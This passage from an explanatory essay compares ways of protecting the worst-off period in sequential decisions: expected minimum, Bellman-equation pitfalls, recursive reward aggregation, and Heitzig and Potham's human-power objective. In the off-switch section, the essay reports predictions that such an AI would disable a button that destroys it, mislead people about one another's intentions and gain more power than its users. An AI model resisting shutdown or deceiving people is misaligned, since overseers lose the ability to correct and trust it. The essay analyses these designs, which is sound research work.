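| (10, 0) or (0, 10), equally likely | 5 | 0 |
| (10, 10) or (0, 0), equally likely | 5 | 5 |
| (4, 4) for certain | 4 | 4 |

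In the first prospect each period has an expected welfare of 5, but in every outcome one period gets 0. An agent that maximises the minimum of expectations prefers this prospect to a sure (4, 4), while one that maximises the expected minimum chooses (4, 4). The expected minimum can never exceed the minimum of expectations, because the minimum of a history is at most the welfare in any one of its periods.

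Economists call the first approach ex ante, because it judges each person's or period's prospects before the uncertainty resolves, and the second ex post. Suppose each period is a different generation. Both generations, if they care about expected welfare, would rather take the gamble than have 4 for certain. This favors the ex ante view, since the ex post agent would overrule them both. A defender of the ex post view can reply that everyone knows in advance that the gamble will leave somebody with 0, and that protecting the worst off means protecting that person, whoever it turns out to be.

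The ex post view also has trouble accounting for the appeal of a fair chance. If an agent can only give 10 to the first generation or toss a coin to decide whether the first or second generation gets it, the expected minimum is 0 either way, so the agent has no reason to toss the coin. An ex ante agent would toss it. But if the first generation wins, the second generation's expected welfare is then 0, so an agent that applies its rule afresh would want to toss again.

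The same choice comes up in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error which actions lead to high rewards. For agents with several objectives, Vamplew and Foale (2026), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment*, recommend averaging first if the agent will carry out its policy many times and the balance over all those runs matters, and averaging last if each run has to be balanced in itself. A bus operator who shortchanges a different district each day might reasonably average first. A plan for all future generations runs only once, so later runs can't make up for bad luck. This seems a good reason to prefer the expected minimum for long horizons.

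An agent that maximizes the expected minimum still accepts some risk of disaster. A plan with a 99% chance of a minimum of 10 and a 1% chance of a minimum of 0 scores 9.9, so the agent prefers it to a guaranteed minimum of 9. A more cautious agent could take the minimum over possible histories as well as over periods. Rao and colleagues come close to this by assuming that an adversary chooses the disturbances.

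### Why the agent has to remember its lowest point

The obvious way to extend the Bellman equation to random outcomes is to average over them:

V(s) = max over actions of the expected value of min{r, V(s′)}.

This equation doesn't give the expected minimum. Suppose welfare is 4 or 8 in period 1 and 0 or 10 in period 2, with all four combinations equally likely. The four minimums are 0, 4, 0 and 8, which average 3. The equation instead replaces period 2's welfare with its average, 5, before taking the minimum with period 1's welfare. This gives 4 or 5, which average 4.5. The minimum of the two periods' expected welfare, 6 and 5, is 5. A guaranteed welfare of 4 in both periods has a higher expected minimum than this gamble, but an agent that uses the equation takes the gamble because it values it at 4.5.

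For any fixed policy, the equation gives a value that lies between the other two scores or equals one of them. In effect, it applies an ex post standard to the present and an ex ante standard to the future, which is hard to defend as a moral view.

Researchers made this mistake early on with maximums, which are useful when only the best result counts, as in a search for drug molecules. According to *To the Max* (Veviurko, Böhmer and de Weerdt, 2024), Quah and Quek wrongly swapped the expectation and the maximum in 2006. Gottipati and colleagues corrected this in 2020, but their derivation still moves an expectation inside the maximum. That step is harmless if nothing is random, as in their test problem, a grid of gold mines where the agent's moves always succeed.

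Veviurko and colleagues give an example in which the faulty equation leads the agent to pick the wrong policy. The first reward is 6 under both policies. The second reward is equally likely to be 12 or 0 under the first policy, and equally likely to be 9 or 7 under the second policy. The expected maximum is 9 under the first policy and 8 under the second, but the faulty equation gives 6 and 8, so the agent picks the second.

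The safety-control equation has a similar weakness. Suppose the margin is 6 now and will then be either 12 or −2 forever, with equal probability. The average future value is 5, so at β = 0.9 the equation gives 0.6 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.1. This is well above zero even though the robot has a 50% chance of permanent failure. Rao and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that any action that could lead out of the safe set already has a negative safety value.

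The equation fails because the best action can depend on what has already happened. *Tackling Decision Processes with Non-Cumulative Objectives Using Reinforcement Learning* (Nägele, Olle and colleagues, 2024) shows this with a two-step problem. The first reward is 1 or −1 with equal probability, whatever the agent does. In the second step, the agent can take a sure 0 or a gamble that gives 1 with 90% probability and −2 otherwise. The agent wants to maximize the expected minimum of the two rewards.

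| First reward | Expected minimum with the sure 0 | Expected minimum with the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.7 |
| −1 | −1 | −1.1 |

After a 1, the agent should gamble, because the sure 0 would lower the minimum. After a −1, it should take the 0, because the minimum can no longer rise and the gamble might lower it. This policy has an expected minimum of −0.15. An earlier method that ignores the first reward always takes the 0 and gets −0.5. Always gambling gives −0.2, the best an agent can do without remembering the first reward.

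Nägele and colleagues therefore add the lowest reward so far to the state. They also replace each reward after the first with the change it makes to that minimum, which is zero or negative. For the stream 6, 8, 3, 5, the new rewards are 6, 0, −3 and 0, which add up to 3, the stream's minimum. Maximising the expected minimum becomes an ordinary problem of maximising an expected sum, which any standard algorithm can solve.

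For simplicity, Nägele and colleagues assume that the process ends. Over an endless horizon we can discount the changes. If mₜ is the lowest level up to period t, and m₀ = 0, then

Σₜ βᵗ⁻¹(mₜ − mₜ₋₁) = (1 − β)(m₁ + βm₂ + β²m₃ + …).

The right side is the expected minimum in a world that ends with probability 1 − β after each period. This third repair also works when outcomes are random. It gives the repeating state a value of 5, and because it is an ordinary discounted sum, its Bellman equation has a unique solution. In a deterministic world it often, but not always, gives the same value as the safety-control equation. For the stream 3, 5, 1, 5, 5, …, it gives 1.38 at β = 0.9, while the safety-control equation gives 1.56 because it averages the 5 and the 1 before comparing them with the 3.

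Tracking the running minimum takes little extra memory. If welfare runs from 0 to 10 and the agent records it to the nearest tenth, the minimum has 101 possible values, however long the process lasts and however many people it affects. By contrast, an agent that maximises the smallest lifetime sum needs a separate total for each person. Learning may still be slow, because most of the new rewards are zero, and all of them are zero once a disaster has fixed the minimum. Nägele and colleagues noticed slow early learning in some related problems with many hundreds of steps, and they suspect that the zero rewards caused it.

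They also trained agents to land a simulated spacecraft, subtracting a penalty for its highest speed from the usual sum of rewards. For a given top speed, these agents earned more of the other rewards than agents penalized for speed at every step.

An agent with this kind of memory must keep measuring rewards after training ends. Vamplew and Foale point out that researchers had overlooked this. Their example has two objectives, which we can think of as the welfare of two people. In the first step, one person, chosen at random, gets 4. In the second, the agent chooses who gets another 4. If it knows who got the first 4, both people always end up with 4. If it doesn't, half the time one person ends up with 8 and the other with nothing, so the expected smaller total is 2.

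This can be a serious obstacle, because a robot may learn a task in a laboratory full of thermal cameras and motion sensors that it won't have later. Vamplew and Foale suggest training a model to predict the missing rewards. In the example, the model can only predict the average of the first step, 2 for each person, so the agent can't tell who got the 4. With only this prediction, the agent should take a route that gives each person 3 for certain if there is one, although with real measurements it could get 4 for each. Vamplew and Foale therefore recommend using the predicted rewards during training too, so that the agent learns to choose the safer route. For an agent that looks after people over decades, the measurements would have to continue for decades as well.

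### Recursive reward aggregation

*Recursive Reward Aggregation* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a general method for replacing the discounted sum with another score without changing the rewards or the state. It works for any score that an agent can compute by processing the rewards one at a time, from last to first, while keeping a fixed number of values. The designer specifies the starting values, a rule for updating them with each reward, and a final step that turns them into a score.

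| Score | Starting numbers | Update with reward r | Final step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted sum | s = 0 | r + βs | none |
| Minimum | n = ∞ | min{r, n} | none |
| Discounted minimum | n = ∞ | min{r, βn} | none |
| Range | highest = −∞, lowest = ∞ | update both | highest − lowest |
| Average | count = 0, total = 0 | add 1 to the count and r to the total | total ÷ count |

Each update rule gives a Bellman equation. Tang and colleagues prove that the equation has only one solution if the update is a contraction. The plain minimum isn't a contraction, so the theorem doesn't cover it, and an endless task would run into the problem of the repeating state. In tasks that end, the value at the end is set to infinity, which determines all the earlier values. The method can't handle the median, because no fixed set of numbers is enough to compute it exactly.

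In a simulated moon landing, agents trained to maximize their lowest reward descended cautiously, with fewer sudden changes in thrust, which made crashes less likely. The same objective failed on two walking robots. The one-legged robot's lowest rewards usually came from the penalty for moving its joints, so it stopped moving them and fell over. The four-legged robot stayed close to the ground and then collapsed.

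Falling ends the run in these tasks, and the minimum doesn't penalise a run for ending early. A run with rewards of 5 and 5 scores 5, but if it continued with a 4 and then a hundred more 5s, it would score only 4. An agent that maximises the minimum over the periods that actually occur can therefore prefer a short future to a long one with a single slightly worse period. A designer who doesn't want this has to assign a low value to ending the run.

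In the most practical test, agents divided money among 11 sectors of the American stock market, using data from 2006 to 2021. They aimed for a high Sharpe ratio, which is the average return divided by the standard deviation of returns. In the test years, agents trained with recursive aggregation averaged 1.12, compared with 0.48 for the method of Nägele and colleagues and 0.29 for an older approximation. However, the standard deviation across the five training runs was 0.92 for recursive aggregation and 0.79 for the method of Nägele and colleagues, so the gap between them may be partly luck. The Sharpe ratio penalises unusually good periods as well as bad ones, so the result is weak evidence about protecting the worst period.

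When transitions are random, the method Tang and colleagues use doesn't in general maximise the expected minimum. They say that with proximal policy optimisation, an algorithm that chooses actions partly at random, their method in effect optimises the minimum of expected rewards. Their version of Q-learning, which moves each estimate towards the latest result, would average min{r, V(s′)} over random outcomes. In the example where a reward of 4 or 8 is followed by one of 0 or 10, that average is 4.5, whereas the expected minimum is 3 and the minimum of expected rewards is 5.

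Tang and colleagues argue that the expected minimum and the minimum of expectations are both legitimate objectives, and that the choice between them depends on the application. That may be true for a robot, but a designer who wants to protect the worst-off period needs to know which one the agent maximizes.

For designers who want the expected minimum, Tang and colleagues suggest estimating the whole probability distribution of the future minimum instead of a single number. Even with that distribution, the agent in the two-step problem would need to know whether the first reward was 1 or −1.

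## Objectives proposed for AI agents, and how they weigh present against future people

An agent doesn't have to remember its lowest point if it replaces the minimum with a sum in which low levels weigh very heavily. Heitzig and Potham proposed such an objective for AI systems in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) and derived a revised version from axioms in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026). The AI maximises people's power, meaning their ability to attain whatever goals they might have, rather than their welfare, so it doesn't need to know what anyone actually wants.

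### From one person's goals to long-term power

For each goal a person might have, the AI estimates the person's chance of attaining it, discounted for delay. If Ana is certain to reach a goal in ten periods and the discount factor is 0.99, the figure is 0.90. The AI squares these figures, adds them up over all goals and takes the logarithm to base 2, which gives Ana's power in bits. Someone who can bring about any one of four outcomes for certain has 2 bits. Because the figures are squared, reliable control counts for more. A person choosing between two certain outcomes has 1 bit, while a person choosing between two coin tosses, with four different possible outcomes in total, has 0 bits.

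The AI then combines everyone's power I into present power P:

P = −log₂(2^(−I₁) + 2^(−I₂) + …).

If Ana has 3 bits and Ben has 1, the sum in brackets is 1/8 + 1/2 and P is about 0.68. If Ben lost his last bit, his term would rise to 1, and P would fall however much Ana gained. This protection weakens with more people. If Ana, Ben and Cleo have 1 bit each, the AI can raise P by taking Ben's bit as long as the other two end up with more than 2 bits each. The 2026 version multiplies each person's power by an adjustable parameter before combining them. A designer would have to set it at about 33 to keep one person's last bit from being traded for gains to everyone else in a population of 8 billion.

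The last step combines the periods. Leaving chance aside, and writing β for the AI's discount factor and h for its aversion to inequality between periods, long-term power is

L = −log₂(2^(−hP₁) + β2^(−hP₂) + β²2^(−hP₃) + …).

Heitzig and Potham derive this form from eight axioms. Apart from continuity, monotonicity and a technical condition on combining separate situations, they are:

- "Momentism": only the sequence of present-power levels matters.
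- Independence: if two histories have the same power in some period, that level doesn't affect their ranking.
- Prefix independence: adding the same opening period to two histories doesn't affect their ranking.
- Impatience: of two unequal levels, it is better to have the higher one first.
- Disempowerment focus: an extra final period in which everyone has unlimited power changes nothing.
- Delay invariance: the ranking stays the same if every goal becomes harder to attain by the same factor.

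The two independence axioms lead to a discounted sum of some function of power, much as in Koopmans's theorem, whereas sustainable discounted utilitarianism avoids this form by dropping independence. Delay invariance then requires the function of power to be linear or exponential. Heitzig and Potham list three possible forms and choose the one that penalises inequality between periods. Their disempowerment axiom requires this choice, because under the other two forms an extra period of unlimited power would raise the score without limit.

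Impatience rejects finite anonymity outright. The impossibility theorems don't force this on a designer here, because histories in Heitzig and Potham's model always end.

### How soft the minimum is

The discount factor and the aversion parameter interact. For a period t steps from now,

βᵗ × 2^(−hPₜ) = 2^(−h(Pₜ + ct)), where c = log₂(1/β)/h.

The lowest value of Pₜ + ct dominates the sum, so the agent maximises a soft minimum in which each period of delay counts as c extra bits of power. If β = 0.99 and h = 1, c is 0.0145, and a one-period fall of 2 bits about 138 periods away has no more weight than an ordinary period today. With β still at 0.99 and h = 10, the fall must be about 1,380 periods away.

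The next table shows the score when power is 1 in one period and 5 in every other period. The scores use β = 0.99 and are scaled so that a constant level of power gets a score equal to that level.

| Aversion h | Bad period is the 10th | 50th | 500th |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 4.78 | 4.85 | 5.00 |
| 10 | 1.68 | 1.74 | 2.39 |
| 100 | 1.07 | 1.07 | 1.14 |

As h grows, the score approaches the trajectory minimum, which is 1. Adding the same number of bits to every period also leaves the ranking unchanged, so the formula avoids the main fault of the discounted minimum, minₜ βᵗ⁻¹uₜ. Under the discounted minimum, whether the agent attends to the present or to the far future depends on where zero is set.

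Low values of h leave people exposed to slow losses of power, and gradual disempowerment by AI is one of the dangers that motivate the proposal. Suppose power falls by 0.00725 bits a period for 2,000 periods, a total of 14.5 bits, and never recovers. With h = 1 and β = 0.99, the agent treats this as about as bad as an immediate, permanent loss of 1 bit. With h = 10, the equivalent immediate loss is 11.6 bits.

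The same parameter, h, also limits how large a present loss the agent will accept in exchange for sufficiently large later gains. Starting from constant power with β = 0.99, an agent with h = 1.1 would accept a one-period fall of up to 6 bits today. With h = 10 the limit is about 0.66 bits, and a maximin agent would accept no fall at all. A designer can therefore choose an agent between maximin, which rules out every early sacrifice, and patient sums, which require very large ones, though the axioms do not determine h.

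Alarmingly, a history that stops after ten periods scores higher than one that continues, however well it continues, because every period adds a positive amount to the formula's sum and so lowers the score. To avoid rewarding an early end, the designer has to model a catastrophe as a lasting state in which the victims still count and have little power. Extra people also lower the score. Doubling the number of equally powerful people reduces P by one bit. Heitzig and Potham keep the set of people fixed, and they expect problems of population ethics in very large settings. An agent that plans for unborn generations would run into those problems immediately.

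### Moments before lives

Heitzig and Potham combine power across people first and then across periods. In an appendix they give the reverse order, in which the AI works out each person's lifetime power and then combines the results across people. The table compares the two orders on invented plans, without discounting. Both use an aversion parameter of 1 in the first step and 2 in the second.

| Plan | Ana's power | Ben's power | People first | Lives first |
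|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taking turns | 1, then 2 | 2, then 1 | −0.17 | −0.17 |
| Ana always behind | 1, then 1 | 2, then 2 | −0.17 | −0.32 |
| Both low, then both high | 1, then 2 | 1, then 2 | −0.32 | −0.17 |

If the AI first combines everyone's welfare within each period, it doesn't take into account that Ana is always the worst off, whereas if it first combines each person's welfare over their lifetime, it doesn't take into account that a period is bad for everyone. This is the old dispute about whether to assess welfare at each moment or over whole lives.

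The 2025 paper used the first and third plans to explain why an AI should limit trades between periods, and required h to be above 1. The 2026 version requires only that h be positive. At h = 1 the two plans tie, and below 1 the agent prefers the plan in which everybody is badly off at once. The weaker requirement therefore no longer guarantees the preference that motivated the parameter.

Heitzig and Potham describe their reasons for aggregating power across people before aggregating it over time as mostly pragmatic. This order yields a measure of present power that the AI can use as a reward in ordinary reinforcement learning. It also lets designers use power as a constraint, so that an AI could serve its current user but take only actions after which expected long-term power is at least as high as if present power stayed constant forever.

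### Chance and soft choices

When outcomes are uncertain, the agent averages the sum in L over possible histories before taking the logarithm. It can also raise the sum to a power before averaging, to express aversion to uncertainty, but the objective has a Bellman equation only when the exponent is 1. In that case, the agent needs no record of the past and keeps to its own plans.

With that exponent, low probability works like delay. If h = 1, a one-in-a-million chance of losing 20 bits weighs as much as an ordinary outcome, and if h = 10, the same chance of losing only 2 bits weighs as much. As h grows, the score approaches the lowest level in any possible history, which is a far more cautious objective than the expected trajectory minimum.

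Heitzig and Potham also have the AI choose its actions at random, with better actions more likely, because the measure of power may be wrong. They argue that delay doesn't weaken the AI's incentives, since it subtracts the same amount from the score of every action. That holds only if nothing that counts toward the score happens during the delay. Suppose two actions have identical effects for 1,000 periods, after which one of them leaves power 2 bits lower forever. With β = 0.99, h = 1 and the degree of randomness from the 2025 experiment, the AI picks the harmful action 49.98% of the time. If the harm began at once, the odds against picking that action would be about 1,000 to 1. Raising h to 10 protects people in the far future much better, making the odds against picking the action with the delayed harm about 200 million to 1.

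### What such an AI would do

Heitzig and Potham predict from small models that the AI would offer people a manageable number of options, make binding commitments so that people can plan around it, and tend to follow social norms. It would sometimes ask for confirmation. If a person gives the wrong command 10% of the time, asking once raises the discounted chance of the right outcome from 0.89 to 0.96, and asking a second time lowers it slightly. They also predict that the AI might mislead people about one another's intentions if false beliefs helped them coordinate, and that it might gain more power than the people it serves.

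The prediction about off switches depends on how the AI weighs the future. Heitzig and Potham expect the AI to leave a pause button enabled in most cases but to disable a button that would destroy it, because the loss of its help would be permanent. In their numerical example, the AI's help is worth 10 bits, and the AI allows pausing if it expects to be paused for less than about one period in eleven. However, that calculation raises the person's power to an exponent, whereas the objective's formula puts the person's power in the exponent. With the formula as defined and both aversion parameters set to 1, the threshold is about one period in a thousand.

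Patience makes such an AI harder to remove. Suppose its help is worth only 1 bit and it expects to be paused 1% of the time. With a discount factor of β = 0.9, it enables the destroy button if it thinks the chance of someone pressing it is below 1.9% per period. With β = 0.99, that chance must be below 0.17%, because the AI gives more weight to the power people would lose in the future without its help.

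The 2025 paper reports one experiment. In a small grid world, a locked door stood between a person and the square they wanted to reach. The robot didn't know the person's goal, but in all five training runs it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and step out of the way. This shows that an agent can learn to help without guessing anyone's goal. It provides almost no evidence about fairness over time, because there was only one person and opening the door made no period worse. The value of h was 1.1, at which a late disaster carries very little weight.

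### Helping the worst off at every step

An agent with less knowledge of the future could help whoever is worst off now. *Policy Design in Long-Run Welfare Dynamics* (Wu, Abebe and colleagues, 2025) compares this with helping whoever would gain most. In its model, a planner can help a fixed number of people in each period. On average, those who get help gain welfare and everyone else loses some. The paper assumes that better-off people gain at least as much from help as worse-off people, and lose no more without it. It also assumes that the limits on gains and losses are the same for everyone, and that there is enough help to offset all the losses even when gains are lowest and losses highest.

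Under these assumptions they prove that, in the long run, helping the worst off makes average welfare grow at least as fast as seeking the largest gain. For example, suppose the planner can help one person in ten each period. Help raises a person's welfare by between 12 units, if they are very poor, and 15, if they are very rich. Those who go without lose between 1 unit, if very poor, and 0.5, if very rich. A planner that helps the worst off gradually lifts everyone to the level where help adds the most and losses are smallest, so average growth approaches (15 − 9 × 0.5)/10, or 1.05 units a period. A planner that seeks the largest gain ends up always helping the same person, who gains 15 units a period while the other nine lose 1 each, so average growth is 0.6.

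If help is too scarce to save everyone, the result reverses. When help is worth only 2 to 4 units, all ten people become worse off under the planner that spreads it, and average welfare falls by 0.7 per period. Concentrating help on one person limits the fall to 0.5 per period.

This result supports maximin less than it seems to. Wu and colleagues also show that choosing whom to help at random does just as well in the long run, so the advantage comes from spreading help around. The losing utilitarian policy is also short-sighted. A utilitarian who planned ahead in this model would see that lifting everyone produces more welfare in the long run. The result also depends on poor people losing more than others when they get no help. The policies tied in simulations where losses were the same at every level of welfare, and the utilitarian policies did better where the better off lost more.

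In a simulation that started from American household survey data on income, the policy of seeking the largest gain stayed ahead for a few hundred periods before falling behind. With a discount factor of β = 0.99, all periods after 300 together have only about 5% of the total weight, so a discounting agent could still prefer that policy.

### Optimal, sustainable and safe policies

In *When optimization for governing human-environment tipping elements is neither sustainable nor safe*, Barfuss, Donges and colleagues (2018) showed that standards for long-run policy can differ widely. Their Markov decision process has two states, prosperous and degraded. In the prosperous state, a cautious policy guarantees a modest reward. A risky policy usually gives a larger one but may cause a collapse, after which rewards are zero until the environment recovers.

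They call a policy optimal if it has the highest discounted value from every state, sustainable if its value is above some acceptable minimum in every state the agent ends up visiting, and safe if the agent never ends up in the degraded state. They found all eight combinations of these properties, even without discounting.

Suppose the risky reward is 1 and the cautious reward is 0.5, with a 10% chance of collapse and a 20% chance of recovery per period. The acceptable minimum is 0.3.

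| Discount factor | Value of the risky policy when prosperous | Value when degraded |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.14 |
| 0.9 | 0.68 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The risky policy is optimal in every row, since the cautious policy is worth 0.5, but the risky policy is never safe. At a discount factor of 0.5 it is also unsustainable. It counts as sustainable when the agent is more patient, because the value of the degraded state includes the later recovery, but what happens to people doesn't change. The environment still spends a third of the time in the degraded state. If each period is a different generation, the people who live then get nothing, and their descendants' recovery doesn't help them.

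An agent with Heitzig and Potham's objective is less willing to risk a collapse. Suppose power is 4 bits under the risky policy, 2 under the cautious one and 0 after a collapse. The risky policy has the higher average, 2.67 bits, but with h = 1 and no discounting the agent values it at only 1.4, so it chooses the cautious policy. It would choose the risky policy if the chance of collapse were below 5% a period. With h = 10, the chance would have to be below about one in five million.

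When all the parameters were varied over their full range and the standards disagreed, the policy was most often optimal but neither sustainable nor safe. Barfuss and colleagues, who ran this analysis, suggest that the climate may be close to such a case.

### What control engineers have left open

An engineer who wants to protect the worst off has to decide in what order to combine outcomes across people, periods and chance. Hall and colleagues show how much this order matters by adding coin tosses to their example, in which two agents face a task twice. Each time, the task adds either 10 to one agent's score or 8 to both, and lower scores are better.

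| Score | Split both times | Take turns | Toss a coin each time | Toss a coin for who goes first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest expected cost in each round, added up | 16 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Highest actual cost in each round, added up and averaged | 16 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Highest expected total | 16 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Highest actual total, averaged | 16 | 10 | 15 | 10 |

Only the last score differs between the two coin tosses. If the agents toss a coin each time, there is a 50% chance that one of them does the task twice.

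All four scores add up rounds and take expected values, and Hall and colleagues question both steps. A planner could minimise the cost of the worst round instead of the sum, or multiply the rounds together if welfare at different times has no common scale. Over endless horizons it may need to discount the future, and it could also give less weight to the distant past, as in past-discounted fairness. It could replace the expected value with a risk measure that focuses on the worst outcomes. Hall and colleagues leave for further study the properties of these alternatives and how to learn good policies when there is no Bellman equation.

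The engineers also found a practical form of time inconsistency. Many controllers plan several steps ahead, carry out only the first step and then plan again. A household that goes without grid power now in return for more later may therefore never get its compensation. When the engineers reduced the capacity of one line in a simulated grid, the maximin controller planned to spread the burden across all households. In operation, it put an even larger burden on the most affected household than utilitarian control did, and total cost was 13% higher.

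### How language models discount the future

Nobody has written a formula like these into today's language models, but people increasingly ask these models to make decisions with long-term consequences. Several groups have tried to measure how the models weigh the future, usually by offering them hypothetical choices between a sum of money now and a larger one later.

*LLM economicus?* (2024) found that every model it tested discounted future money more steeply than people do. But *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) measured discount rates three to eight times lower than those of people.

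The shape of a discount curve matters as well as its steepness. *Utility Engineering* (2025) had models choose between $1,000 now and other amounts after 1 to 60 months. The choices of OpenAI's GPT-4o closely fitted a hyperbolic curve, in which a delay of d divides value by 1 + kd for some rate k. In larger models, this curve fitted better and constant-rate discounting fitted worse. Hyperbolic discounting gives the distant future more weight than a constant rate that matches it at short delays. But because its discount rate falls with delay, it can lead an agent to break its own plans.

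There is little reason to think that the models' discount curves hold across generations. A model that discounts consistently should become more willing to wait as the reward grows and less willing as the delay grows, but *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that most models, including several that reason before answering, didn't show this pattern at all. If the curves did hold that far, even the patient models would give later generations little weight. At the rates Rios-Sialer and colleagues report, a dollar a century from now would be worth between about 0.6 and 1.7 cents.

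Some models may be imitating people. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025), a model wrote that it had no preferences of its own and had estimated where a typical impatient human would switch. A model's account of its own reasoning is weak evidence of how it reached its answer, but imitation would explain why results vary with wording and setting.

Rios-Sialer and colleagues also tested whether models take deadlines into account. They offered 30 models $20,000 in six months or a much larger sum in ten years, and in some cases set a deadline of one to five years, which only the smaller sum could meet. In those cases Qwen3-4B, a small open model, chose the larger sum about half the time, mostly because of the order in which the options appeared. Only leading commercial models, among them Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4, chose correctly at least 95% of the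 time. By changing the small model's internal activity, the researchers multiplied the odds that it would favour long-term answers by about 3.4. They argue that developers should set a model's attitude to time deliberately and not leave it to emerge from training.

These experiments all concern money, usually for a single recipient. How much a model discounts a delayed payment doesn't show how it would divide welfare between people alive now and people born later. A market interest rate could also justify some of the discounting, even for someone who cares equally about every generation.

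The way developers train models may matter more than any discount rate measured afterwards. Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, argue that training on users' immediate ratings rewards answers that please users now, regardless of their later effects. They cite a year-long study of cancer specialists whose early productivity gains from AI came with a gradual loss of expertise. They acknowledge that training isn't the only cause of these harms, but propose that developers measure and reward long-term well-being. Longer studies of users would extend the horizon by years or perhaps decades, but would still leave out people not yet born, who can't rate answers. A developer who wants a model to count future people therefore has to give them an explicit weight.
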